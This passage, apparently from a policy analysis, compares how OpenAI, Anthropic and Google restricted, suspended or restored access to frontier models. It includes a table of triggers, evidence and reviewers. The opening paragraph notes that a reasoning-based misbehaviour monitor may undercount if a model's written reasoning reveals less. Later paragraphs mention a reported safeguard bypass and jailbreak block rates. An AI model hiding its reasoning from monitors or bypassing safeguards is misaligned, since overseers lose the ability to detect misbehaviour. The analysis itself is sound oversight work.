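This weakness also affects the result of a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended on the model's written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakens its own case, but given that finding, the monitor shouldn't count as a fully independent layer.

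OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within days. OpenAI in effect put the model's most dangerous use, advanced cyber work, in a separate tier by limiting it to a small group of testers, and said that Daybreak Blue would follow.

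By late November, the wider cyber tier had only partly opened. Daybreak Blue users could get relaxed safeguards on Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they needed Red itself. OpenAI says it is working to extend relaxed safeguards on Astra to Blue users, but it hasn't given a date or said what test result would trigger the change, so defenders can't tell whether they are waiting for better safeguards, better identity checks or something else.

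The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US policy organisation, says that OpenAI's disclosure was unusually good, but objects that OpenAI defined the "Critical" threshold and the scale it belongs to, and that OpenAI staff made the assessment. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell how the threshold corresponds to another developer's levels. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, which allowed the launch to go ahead, than against the decision to restrict Astra, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its launch.

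### The cases side by side

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today. The restriction is cautious, but it doesn't by itself show what danger prompted it or what evidence would be needed to lift it, so Argon can't yet be compared with the other cases on most points.

| Decision | Direction | Trigger | Evidence published | Reviewer | Condition for reversal | Days taken |
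|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspended | Public to no access | Amazon's report of a bypass | None in the directive, by Anthropic's account | US government | None stated at the time | Under 1 from the directive |
| Mythos 5 partly restored | No access to vetted | Progress in talks with the government | Little specific to Mythos 5 | US government | None stated | 14 |
| Fable 5 restored | No access to public | New classifier and talks with the government | Block rate for one technique; comparison with weaker models | CAISI, as reported by Anthropic | A severity scale, still in draft | 19 |
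| Trusted Access for Cyber | Standard to relaxed safeguards for vetted users | Demand from defenders | Access rules and examples | OpenAI; CAISI and UK AISI for GPT-5.4-Cyber | Individuals lose access if their account security lapses | Continuing since February |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Limited preview to public | Government request for a preview | Capability tests and effort spent on red-teaming | US government; outside testers | None stated | 13 |
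| GPT-6 Astra | Internal to public, with cyber use restricted | Possible Critical capability | Capability, refusal and alignment tests | OpenAI; outside testers | None stated for the model as a whole | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted launch | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The days are counted from the first public warning to the release for Astra, but from the suspension to the return for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A shorter time isn't necessarily worse, since a developer may have done most of its testing beforehand.

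### Which criteria the decisions met

OpenAI's early handling of Astra came closest to the standard for narrowing access. The company acted once it could no longer rule out a severe capability, and it named the threshold that concerned it. The Fable 5 suspension began with a credible report of a failed safeguard, but the government did not explain in writing how severe the failure was, and the review took far longer than a first check of one technique should take.

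Fable 5's return met only some of the criteria for reopening access. Anthropic knew the cause and reported a result for the original technique, but not for close variants. CAISI's involvement partly met the requirement for an outside tester, but no method or result was published, so others can't tell how demanding its test was.

Anthropic named the weaker models in its comparison, and OpenAI defined the Critical level in advance, which is better than a general assurance of safety. Neither company's posts on these decisions set a maximum jailbreak rate or a maximum acceptable risk. Their evidence could therefore suggest that the safeguards had improved, but no published rule determined whether they had improved enough.

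The strongest operational evidence concerns revocation. Anthropic showed that it could switch off a widely used hosted model within hours, but not selectively. OpenAI can remove one person's trusted access, and its help pages list the account security lapses that lead to removal and the steps for reapplying. OpenAI has no comparable public rule for when it would return all of Astra to a narrower tier.

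Other criteria can't be judged from the public record. The government may have had classified evidence about Fable 5 that would justify a longer suspension. The companies' announcements don't establish whether their classifiers fail closed under load, whether the same safeguards run on every partner's cloud service, or whether staff rehearsed rolling back to an earlier version. OpenAI hasn't explained what it learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's 13-day preview, so outsiders can't tell whether it released the model publicly because of the results or only because the government agreed.
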